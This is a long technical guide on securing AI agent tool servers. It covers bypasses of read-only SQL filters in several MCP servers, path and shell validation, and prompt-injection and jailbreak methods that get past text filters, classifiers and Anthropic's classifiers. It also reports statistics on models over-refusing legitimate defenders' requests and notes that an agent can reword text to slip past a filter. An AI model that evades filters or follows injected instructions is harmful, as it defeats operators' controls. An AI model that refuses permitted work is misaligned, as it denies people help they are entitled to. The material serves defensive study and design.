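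A researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic eight days after the release. Datadog Security Labs found it independently and reported it in April 2025 with a patch. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, published the fix on the day it received the patch. Anthropic corrected its code and retired the server on 29 May, but did not release the corrected version as a package. In August 2025, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week.

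ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a filter that failed in much the same way. Sawicki describes the filter, part of a read-only tool for MySQL, in *CVE-2026-48774*. The tool converted the submitted text to capitals, refused it if it contained anything on a list of dangerous words, and otherwise accepted it if it began with a permitted word such as `SELECT`. It then sent the original text over a connection that allowed several statements at once. Sawicki submitted a harmless read followed by a statement that renamed a table. The database executed both, but the tool returned only the result of the read, so the agent's record would have shown a successful query and no sign of the change.

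Adding the missing word to the list would have fixed little, because Sawicki found that the list also missed statements that change settings, lock tables or end other users' work. The recommended repair is to turn off multiple statements on that connection, parse the text and check every statement in it. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* records the same weakness in another database server, which tested only whether the text began with `SELECT`.

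#### Two bulletins on one denylist

AWS Labs, which publishes open-source projects from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers a Postgres server that is read-only unless the operator permits writing. The server checked each query against a list of forbidden words and patterns. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin of 4 September, states that the list was incomplete, so crafted SQL could change data. An attacker only needs to place the SQL in content that somebody else's agent will process, and doesn't need access to the server.

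The website HOL compared the code before and after the repair, in an article also titled *CVE-2026-85787*. The old filter had missed several classes of input:

- It blocked a command for changing settings, but not a function that does the same thing. The function's name contains the command's name followed by an underscore, so the search for whole words didn't match it. A query could use the function to switch off the rules that limit which rows an account may see.
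- It didn't recognise the names of forbidden functions in quotation marks, though Postgres treats a quoted name and an unquoted one as the same function.
- It tidied up the text before looking for suspicious comments, and the tidying removed some of what it was looking for.

Five days later, AWS published a second bulletin, *CVE-2026-87911* (2026). The read-only check had also allowed a statement that passes data from the database to a program on the same machine. If an operator ran Postgres on their own machine and gave the server a sufficiently powerful account, an attacker could use this statement in read-only mode to run operating system commands, and so do far more than alter the database.

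Version 1.1.7 of the server, published on 25 June, fixed both flaws. It blocks more functions and statements, removes quotation marks from names before searching, and checks the original text for suspicious comments. This closes the known gaps, but the filter is still a denylist, so it is safe only if its developers have anticipated every attack. Both AWS bulletins call a database role with minimal privileges "the strongest control".

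AWS Labs' server for MySQL had a parser mismatch. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), inline comments could get a prohibited statement past the read-only check. Version 1.0.23 fixes this. The bulletin describes the read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and identifies the MySQL user's permissions as the effective boundary.

#### Parsers with gaps

A parser should have prevented most of these failures, since it separates statements, recognises comments and removes the quotation marks from names. Postgres MCP Pro, a server for database maintenance and queries, used one. Its restricted mode had the strongest design of all: it parsed each query and checked its functions against an allowlist. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* explains why it failed. The parser represents a function by a different type of node, or element of the parsed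 tree, depending on where the function appears in the query. The server checked function names in one type of node but allowed another type without checking the name. A caller could therefore run a forbidden function that reads files on the database's machine.

In this case the filter and the database parsed the query into the same structure, but the filter didn't check all of it. George Chen reported the flaw in June 2026. Three months later, *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (Callahan, 2026) found that a proposed fix was under review but no release included it.

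Miggo's *CVE-2026-30860* describes nearly the same mistake in a different validator. The validator had no code for handling array and row nodes, so it skipped everything inside them, including forbidden functions. Two later checks, for permitted tables and suspicious keywords, didn't help because the query used a permitted table and none of the listed keywords.

Both validators would have been safer with a different default. The code that goes through the tree should refuse any type of node that it has no rule for:

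```
check(node):
    if node.type not in permitted_types: refuse
    if node calls a function and its name is not in permitted_functions: refuse
    if node names a table and it is not in permitted_tables: refuse
    for each child of node: check(child)
```

If the developer forgets a node type, this code refuses safe input that contains it. Each permitted type still needs a correct rule. If the developer adds a type to the list without noticing that it can call a function under another label, unsafe calls can get through again.

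#### How common the flaws are

Maximilian Hildebrand, a penetration tester, systematically examined SQL MCP servers that offer a read-only mode. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) reported in August that he had published ways around this mode for 14 servers in July, including the official MariaDB server. By September, he had found ways around it for 18 of the 19 servers he examined, spending no more than 30 minutes on each, according to his German-language talk *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)* (Hildebrand, 2026).

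Vivek sorts the July findings into three groups:

| What the server checked | What the database did | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the text contained common words for writing | It executed a statement missing from the list, in one case a statement that can change a user's password | Parse the query and permit only a single read |
| Whether the text looked like a read | It executed a second statement, or one inside another | Check every statement at every level |
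| Nothing in the other arguments, which the server pasted into its SQL | It executed part of an argument as SQL | Send arguments separately as values |

In at least one case, a combination of flaws allowed the execution of arbitrary code on the database's machine.

The share of 18 in 19 isn't an estimate for all database servers, since Hildebrand may have picked servers that looked weak. The time limit is more informative, because if one person can get around nearly every filter in the sample within half an hour, an attacker with an automated tool and many attempts should have little trouble.

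In a broader review, Akamai researchers used an AI-supported tool to examine about 300 official MCP servers and reported vulnerabilities in only three. The two results don't contradict each other, because most of these servers presumably don't promise read-only SQL, and an automated review can miss flaws that a specialist would find.

One of the three was the server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. Its query tool took five arguments, including the query and the database name. The server checked the query but not the database name, which it pasted in front of the query. The validator read only the first part of the combined text. A pattern or a list can reliably check a short, fixed value like a database name, but the server used neither. Apache released a fix in December 2025.

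The server for Apache Pinot, another such database, checked only whether a query began with `SELECT`, and it didn't require callers to log in. StarTree, which maintains the server, added an optional login. According to Akamai, this made the flaw less severe but left the weak check in the code.

### File paths

The shop keeps its invoices in one folder, and the agent has a tool for reading them. The server can't confine the agent to that folder just by checking that each path begins with the folder's name. A neighbouring folder called `invoices-private` would also pass the check, because its name begins with `invoices`. A path can also start in the right folder and then leave it through `..`, which means "one folder up". And a file in the folder may be a symbolic link, which points to a file somewhere else.

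All three are mismatches between the text of the path and the place where the operating system ends up. The server should therefore let the operating system resolve the path first, following every link and every step upwards, and compare the result component by component:

```
root   = resolve("/srv/shop/invoices")
target = resolve(join(root, requested_path))

if the first components of target are not exactly those of root: refuse
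```

A component is the name of one folder or file, so `invoices-private` no longer matches `invoices`. The server then opens `target` rather than the path the agent sent.

A program with write access to the folder could still replace a file with a link after the check and before the file is opened. Linux can prevent this by resolving and opening a path in a single step that fails if the path leaves a given folder. A separate account or container that can reach only the invoices also works.

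The shop can avoid most of this by having the agent send an invoice number instead of a file path. The server then looks up the file that belongs to that invoice, so there is no path to check.

### Shell commands

Shell commands are the hardest of these inputs to filter. Before it starts the named program, the shell interprets many characters specially, such as those that join two commands or insert the output of one into another. In CVE-2025-66032, Claude Code parsed some shell commands incorrectly, so its read-only check could accept commands that can run arbitrary code.

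An allowlist of program names is not enough even if the parsing is perfect, because many everyday programs have an option that makes them run another program. Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) describes a case in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Flowise limited which commands its users could configure and removed special characters from them. Researchers at OX Security got around both measures by using the standard, documented options of a permitted command, so nothing in the text looked suspicious.

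A server that has to run programs can do so without a shell. It passes a fixed program name and a list of separate arguments directly to the operating system, so characters that are special to the shell have no special meaning. The developer sets the options, and the agent supplies only values such as a file name or a date. The server also has to prevent the program from treating a value as an option, for instance by refusing values that begin with a hyphen. A tool like this can do much less than a terminal.

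### Whether to filter text at all

One could conclude from so many failures that validating program text is itself a mistake. Datadog Security Labs point out that developers of an ordinary application would never execute SQL that a user had written. They write the SQL themselves and let the user fill in values, which the database receives separately and never interprets as commands. Agents often need more freedom than this, and filters are an attempt to allow it while blocking dangerous actions. Callahan objects that developers treat filters and similar controls in the server as if they were boundaries enforced by the database, so a single gap in a parser is enough to defeat them.

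The objection is strong because the filter's developer has to anticipate everything a large and changing language can do, while an attacker needs to find only one thing the developer missed. The database avoids this problem when it checks permissions because it tests the operation it is about to perform, after resolving all the comments, quotation marks and nested queries, so the check and the execution use the same interpretation of the query.

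The team behind LibreDB Studio, a database client, didn't want to depend on a filter over SQL text, as one member explains in Root.cz's *LibreDB Studio 0.17.0 zpřístupňuje databáze AI agentům, ale jen pro čtení* ("LibreDB Studio 0.17.0 opens databases to AI agents, but only for reading"). The program opens SQLite and DuckDB databases read-only and verifies that its SQL Server account can't write. For Postgres it uses a read-only transaction, as the retired reference server did. A read-only transaction is unsafe if the SQL text can end it. LibreDB Studio guards against this by accepting only one query per call, and it also requires an account with minimal permissions.

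Filters are still useful because they need few resources and stop ordinary mistakes early. The documentation for *dbread*, a read-only server on PyPI with five layers of protection, calls the restricted database user "the only non-bypassable guarantee" and presents the other four layers as ways to limit the damage. Unlike most database permissions, a filter can also identify which part of a query was unacceptable, or refuse a legal query that would return a million rows. As the one-millisecond time limit showed, an account without write permission can still disrupt other users if the server lets it send several statements at once.

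A filter is worth having as long as nothing important depends on it, but operators can easily come to depend on one by accident. For example, an operator might see "read-only" in the settings, connect the server with an administrator's password because it is at hand, and never find out that the filter is the only protection.

An agent can get past a denylist without trying to evade it. If its first statement to empty a table returns an error, it may try others until it finds one that isn't on the list. An allowlist of read statements holds up better because it also rejects ways of deleting that nobody anticipated.

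The shop could parse each query, permit only a single `SELECT` on three tables using a short list of functions, and connect to the database with an account that can only read those tables. It can check whether it depends on the filter to block writes by switching the filter off in a test copy and sending a series of writes, all of which should still fail.

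## Free-text arguments and paraphrase evasion

A database interprets SQL by fixed rules, so a server can predict much of what a query will do. The body of an email has no such rules, and its effect depends on how the reader interprets it. The same is true of other free text that an agent writes. A query to an outside search engine can reveal a customer's address, a report can include invented figures, and a prompt for another model can contain instructions to misuse its tools.

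Suppose the shop's agent may answer customers by email but must not promise refunds, because only the refund tool checks whether one is due. The developers add a rule that blocks any email containing the word "refund":

| Email | Promises a refund? | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| "You will get a refund by Friday." | Yes | Blocks it |
| "We'll send your money back by Friday." | Yes | Allows it |
| "I can't promise a refund until we've seen a photo." | No | Blocks it |
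| "Yes, that's right." (in reply to "So I'll get my $18.50 back?") | Yes | Allows it |

The developers could add "money back" to the list of blocked phrases. The rule would then block an email that explains the shop's money-back guarantee and still miss "we'll credit your card". No list of words can catch an email whose promise depends on the customer's question.

Paraphrase evasion means getting a forbidden request past a filter by rewording it or encoding it differently. As with a denylist for SQL, an agent may do this without trying to evade the filter, such as by leaving out "refund" after seeing the word in an error message.

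### Ways around a text filter

Some of these evasions disappear if the server normalizes the text, which means converting it to a standard form before the filter examines it.

| Method | In the shop's emails | Effect of normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Money back" instead of "refund" | None |
| Translation | The promise is in Portuguese | None |
| Encoding | The text is in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits | The server can decode common encodings, but not a private code |
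| Look-alike characters | A Cyrillic "е" replaces the Latin "e" | Removes most of them, with a table of look-alikes |
| Splitting across fields | Half the sentence is in the subject line and half in the body | Works if the server joins the fields first |

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines a normal form called NFKC. Converting text to NFKC turns the extra-wide letters used in East Asian text into ordinary ones, but it keeps the Cyrillic "е" separate from the Latin "e". The server therefore also needs a table of look-alikes, and it should remove invisible characters.

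Normalization can damage legitimate text. NFKC turns "m²" into "m2", and a table that replaces look-alike letters would garble a Russian customer's name. The server can avoid this by checking a normalized copy and sending the original. With SQL, checking one version and executing another is risky because the filter and the database can parse them differently. This is less of a concern for messages to customers, because people read look-alike letters as the same, so the normalized copy is closer to what the customer sees.

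Customer emails don't need long strings of random-looking characters, so the server can refuse emails that contain them without decoding the strings. But it can't recognise a private code made of ordinary words. To catch a promise spread over several emails, the filter also has to check the earlier ones. To handle rewording and translation, it needs some representation of what the text means.

### Trained classifiers and model judges

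A text classifier learns from labelled examples to tell forbidden text from permitted text. Many classifiers first turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so "we'll send your money back" and "you will get a refund" have similar embeddings. The classifier then scores the text, and the server blocks it if the score is above a threshold.

Whether a filter catches a kind of attack can depend on its threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests an embedding-based filter on kinds of attack that weren't in its training data. At the default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught all 100 harmful requests encoded in Base64 but none of the 60 split into structured parts. At a threshold of 0.03, it caught all 160. Lowering the threshold usually also blocks more harmless text.

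A model judge is a general language model that is given a rule in plain language and decides whether a text breaks it. It needs no training examples. It can also be given the customer's last message, which gives it a chance of catching a reply like "Yes, that's right." But it takes much longer than a keyword search, because a large model must process every email before the server can send it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, compared general models with a small classifier that they had trained to find prompt injections in web pages. Most of the injections came from real websites. Each page appeared in the test twice, once with the injection and once without. These are the results for pages in HTML, with the share caught calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rate:

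| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

The small classifier was also faster and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. But the test probably overstates how well every detector performs. Chen and colleagues had three language models vote on which pages contained an injection and kept only those with at least four of six votes, so attacks that the models tend to miss are underrepresented. The small classifier also had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection.

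The study's results are a good reason to run the judge separately from the agent. Fifteen models also worked as agents on the pages with injections. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it when detection was its only task.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a filter on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can change the text after each failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers of this kind. Their automated attacks repeatedly try a text on the defended system, score the result and use the score to improve the next text. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break some of the defences. Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but in the new tests, attacks succeeded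 more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Four of the defences were filters. The automated search succeeded in more than 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine company procedure, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless texts. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks.

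The automated search received the filter's score after every attempt, which a shop's server does not need to return, so the percentages apply less to the shop. However, the human attackers also succeeded with only limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Later studies mostly agree that adaptive attacks do better than fixed ones, though they differ on how much:

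- *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested existing defences on a small model. The success rate of the best attack on each averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.
- *WARD* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers kept attacking it and retraining it on the attacks that succeeded. In their tests, this brought the attack success rate down to 0%. Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that similar training made image classifiers more robust, though only against the types of attack used in training.
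- *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), from November, tests current models without a separate filter. The most robust one, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget.

Ordinary code held up better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), where an adaptive attacker tried to make models reveal secrets. The only one of nine set-ups that held used application code to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This method suits secrets because code can search for a known value, but a promise can be worded in countless ways.

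This doesn't prove that deterministic checks withstand every adaptive attack. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* called that an open question and proposed a protocol for testing it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented filters in daily use. They are meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version required 23.7% more computation and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries.

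*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Some scattered a harmful question across a long, harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic replaced the prompt classifier with one that checks the answer together with the prompt. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, at 0.009 per thousand attempts instead of 0.019.

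The current design has two stages to save computing power. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange with very little computation. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak, a method that works for most forbidden questions. Experts outside the test programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

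UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since automated the search for such methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the resulting jailbreaks got past the classifiers in at least 92% of cases on each of the three Claude models tested. The search is flagged many times before it succeeds, so UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

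Even an imperfect filter can slow attackers considerably. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) reports that the time the institute needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although it eventually broke every system it tested.

Developers can partly choose how often their classifiers raise false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*). In August 2026, it reported that an update had cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Unless the update also let many harmful queries through, most of the earlier diversions had been false alarms. For Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more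 capable at it.

The shop couldn't easily copy this system. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject, and the company has plenty of examples to train them on. The probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a tool server normally doesn't have.

### Legitimate requests that look harmful

Judging text by its similarity to harmful text penalises people whose work involves harmful things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale Labs, examined 2,390 requests that students made to language models during a cyber defence competition. The students were defending live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of those about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

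The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests without them, a ratio of 2.72. Combining these rates with the overall refusal rate shows that only about 5% of requests contained such words and that they accounted for roughly one in eight refusals. This helps explain why the words alone predicted refusals poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Campbell and colleagues found that a list of suspicious words and claims of authorization scored 0.572, while embeddings of the whole request scored 0.827. The models were therefore doing more than matching keywords, but they still refused many legitimate requests.

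The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. Removing the mention from the same requests lowered refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned to refuse such requests because attackers also claim to be authorized. Campbell (2026) argues in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that authorization should reach the system as a separate signal instead of as text in the prompt. The shop's server already does this by checking the caller's token.

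The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse less. The 12.2% also includes vague or evasive answers, so the share of outright refusals was lower. The study tested models' refusals to help rather than filters on a tool server, but a model judge on a server has the same difficulty telling a defender from an attacker by wording alone.

### False alarms and repeated attempts

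Suppose the shop's agent sends 100,000 emails, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of harmful emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- Harmful emails caught: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- Harmless emails flagged: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flagged emails that are harmful: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the alarms are false, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the emails. If its false-alarm rate were 0.05%, similar to the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, it would flag 50 harmless emails, and about 15% of the alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the classifier could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless emails. At GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate for web pages, it would flag more than 14,000 harmless emails.

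The other calculation generalises the earlier one for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with a chance p of getting through, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The classifier above misses 10% of harmful emails, so p = 0.1. With 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 22 attempts, it is about 90%. If a better classifier missed only 1%, the attacker would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

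Figures for prompt injection against models show that real attempts are rarely independent. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Those for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rest come from Chen and colleagues, who rewrote each injection after every failure.

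| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | Up to 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | Up to 64 | 27% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | Up to 64 | 32% | 95.4% |

The formula's figure is too high if some attacks fail every time, as may have happened with Opus 4.7, and too low if the attacker learns from each failure, as happened with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2. A filter's success rate against single attempts therefore isn't enough to predict how it will do against a persistent attacker.

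A long series of failed attacks doesn't prove that a system is safe either. Willison (2026) describes a public test in which 6,000 attempts to manipulate an AI assistant failed. If those were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate would be below about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. But that bound doesn't apply to more skilled attackers, who weren't in the sample, and Willison still advises against using such an assistant where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

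### What theory rules out

Better classifiers will make fewer errors, but two theoretical papers show that some filters can't be perfect.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with Rice's theorem, which already limits filters for shell commands. Their main result also covers ordinary text of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as a cipher.
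- The recipient may know how to reverse the transformation, but the filter doesn't know which one the recipient knows.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any disguised version that the recipient can decode.

For any permitted email and any forbidden text, some reversible transformation turns the text into exactly that email. The model may have used this transformation and the recipient may be able to undo it, so a filter that is never wrong would have to forbid the email too. The same is true of every other permitted email, so such a filter has to permit everything or nothing.

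An agent can leak information even through a filter that permits only two different emails. It could use one email to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and send a 16-digit number in 54 emails.

The theorem matters more for rules that protect secrets than for rules against promising refunds. An accomplice may be waiting to decode a secret, but an ordinary customer can't read a coded promise of a refund and won't expect any money. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to filters that examine the prompt along with the output, or that use the model's internal activity.

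*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Its main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set amount of computation that using more computers can't speed up. Cryptographers have plausible designs for them but haven't proved that the puzzles can't be solved faster.

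An attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to extract the puzzle and solve it, then follows the instruction. A much faster filter doesn't have time to do this, and it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness can exist, but they don't prove that today's models have it. They had to construct a model that looks for puzzles and solves them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. But they point out that people have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

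The paper also has results under other assumptions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a slower filter can't recognise the harmful prompts. A filter on the model's output can also fail when the harm itself is hard to recognise, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Letting the filter rewrite prompts doesn't always help.

Neither paper rules out a filter that stops most real attacks. Ball and colleagues' results also don't rule out filters with access to the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probe. A tool server usually has neither that access nor the time to run a judge as powerful as the agent on every call, so the limits are relevant to its input filters. They don't apply to restrictions on what a call can do, whatever its text means.

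### Designs that avoid judging meaning

The shop can avoid most of these problems by not letting the agent write the email. Its tool could accept just an order number and the name of a template:

```json
{
  "name": "send_order_email",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A-1042",
    "template": "ask_for_photo"
  }
}
```

The server finds the customer's address in the order, inserts the name of the item into a template that an employee wrote in advance, and sends the email. No template available to the agent mentions a refund. The server itself sends the refund confirmation after `issue_refund` succeeds. The agent therefore cannot promise a refund by email, and it supplies no free text that it could reword, translate or encode.

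Glukhov and colleagues suggest templates of this kind for an email assistant, since people can check every template before the assistant uses it. The blanks need the same care, because a date or an amount from the shop's records is safe to insert, but a blank for a "personal note" would let the agent write free text again. The agent can also pick the wrong template, such as one saying that a parcel has been sent when it hasn't. The server can check the order for this before sending the email.

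Some tasks do need free text. The server can then limit who receives it and what it can affect:

| Argument | Possible harm | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Email body | Customer data reaches a stranger | The server sends it only to the address on the order |
| Search query | A customer's address reaches an outside company | The tool searches only the shop's own catalogue |
| Report | Invented sales figures | The server inserts the figures, and the agent's comments appear separately |
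| Prompt for another model | The other model misuses its tools | That model has no tools and can return only one of a few listed answers |

Even when the server fixes the recipient, the agent can still write something false to that person. For emails that no template covers, such as a reply to an unusual complaint, the shop can offer a tool that saves a draft but can't send it. An employee then reads the draft together with the conversation and decides whether to send it. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a compromised model caused average harm of 0.69 on a scale of 10 under their strictest monitor, and 0.26 when humans also reviewed risky calls. The simulations used assumed error rates for the reviewers.

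If reviewing every draft takes too long, a classifier can choose which ones need review. In the example with 100,000 emails, it would set aside about 1,009, and an employee would need about 17 hours to read them at one minute each. A false alarm would delay an email instead of blocking it, but one of the ten harmful emails would still go out without review. The shop may accept that risk for an unauthorised promise of $18.50, but it shouldn't for an email that could contain other customers' data.

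## Rules that cover several calls and the origin of data

Suppose customers learn that the shop's agent refunds $5 to anyone who says their mug arrived scratched. In one day, 2,000 customers try it, and the shop loses $10,000. Every refund passes the check in `issue_refund`, because each customer has a recent order with more than $5 left on it.

The shop also gives the agent `email_partner`, a tool for emailing couriers and suppliers that accepts any address because partners change often. Another tool, `get_customer`, returns the customer's home address and phone number. Each tool is harmless alone, but if the agent reads the record and then emails an outside address, the customer's data may leave the shop. A planted order note could have supplied that address.

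A gate that checks each call on its own can't enforce rules that depend on earlier calls or on where data came from. It gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, and the two-thousandth $5 refund looks just like the first. Looking up the order doesn't help, because the order doesn't record the other 1,999 refunds. Similarly, an email that mentions a street is a leak if the street came from the customer's record, but not if the courier supplied it. The email is the same in both cases, so the server needs a record of earlier calls to enforce either kind of rule.

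### Running totals

The shop can stop the first problem with a running total. If a customer is due a refund of *a*, and *L* is the limit, the server pays only if:

*a* + (all refunds requested in the last 24 hours) ≤ *L*

If the shop normally refunds about $400 a day and never more than $900, it might set *L* at $1,500. The trick then stops after at most 300 refunds. But the server then also refuses refunds to honest customers until older refunds drop out of the window, so anyone who can trigger refunds can block everyone else's by using up the limit. A lower limit per customer keeps one person from doing this alone, and an alert at $1,000 gives staff time to find the cause.

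A rate limit works the same way but counts calls instead of money. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services released Dogwood, a language for both kinds of limit that adds rules about past events to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists its main operators, which test whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved, and what the values add up to.

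The article also describes an easy mistake to make with totals. For example, a rule caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule counts only completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request is checked, so all three go through and $6,000 goes out. If it counts requested transfers, the server refuses the third. `issue_refund` already reserves the money on an order before paying, and it also needs to reserve that amount against the shop-wide total in the same database transaction.

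*Agenra* counts a call against its limit before the tool runs, and the call still counts if it fails. Dyad, an app builder that *Agenra* uses as a test case, restores a user's message allowance if the message fails. Restoring the allowance is fairer, but for payments it is safe only once the server has confirmed that no money moved.

Dogwood may take longer to evaluate rules about history as the log grows, and Cedar's tools for analysing rules automatically don't work on them.

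### Required and forbidden orders

Other rules concern the order of calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the documentation for its hosted version of Dogwood, has a rule that permits a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the last hour. An agent therefore can't transfer money to an account number it made up. Similarly, the shop could have `email_partner` accept only addresses that its partner directory has recently returned. That would block emails to an address planted in an order note, but not an email that tells a real courier too much.

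A rule can also forbid making calls in a particular order. In AWS's example of two actions that exclude each other, the operator needs two rules, one for each order. The shop needs only one, which forbids writing to a courier after reading the customer's record, because the reverse order does no harm.

A limit should count requests, but a prerequisite should require a successful response, because a failed lookup confirms nothing. Another of AWS's examples combines the two, making an approval valid for one transfer by permitting a transfer only if none has completed since the approval. By the same reasoning as with the $5,000 cap, two transfers requested at once could both pass, since neither has completed yet. *Agenra* avoids this by handling one call at a time and marking the approval as used before the tool runs.

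### Withdrawing a tool after a read

A rule that forbids calling one tool after another covers only that pair of tools. If five tools return private data and four can send data out, blocking every combination takes 20 such rules. Taint tracking replaces these rules with marks on the conversation. The server marks a conversation as private once a tool has returned private data, and as untrusted once a tool has returned text that an outsider may have written. Each sending tool then needs only one rule, which checks the marks.

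For the email example, the marks give four states. Each cell shows what the server does with a call and which state follows:

| State | `get_customer` | `read_partner_email` | `email_partner` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | Allow, then "private" | Allow, then "untrusted" | Allow |
| Private | Allow | Allow, then "both" | Refuse |
| Untrusted | Allow, then "both" | Allow | Allow |
| Both | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

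The agent can email a courier at the start of the conversation. After it reads the customer's record, the server refuses an identical email. The marks stay until the conversation ends, because what the agent has read stays in the model's input.

The shop could instead refuse emails only in the state "both", on the theory that an agent leaks data only if someone tells it to. The agent could then give a courier the customer's address, but the rule would no longer protect against an ordinary mistake, such as sending the address to the wrong courier.

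Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, examines how early a server has to withdraw a tool. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one wouldn't also disclose. Suppose an agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret:

- If the server withdraws the sending tool after both, an injected call can send the secret first.
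- If the server withdraws it between the two, an injected call can still send private data that the agent remembered from before.
- If the server withdraws it before the email, neither can happen.

The shop's table leaves `email_partner` available in the "untrusted" state, which is safe only if the agent's starting input contains no private data, such as notes from an earlier chat.

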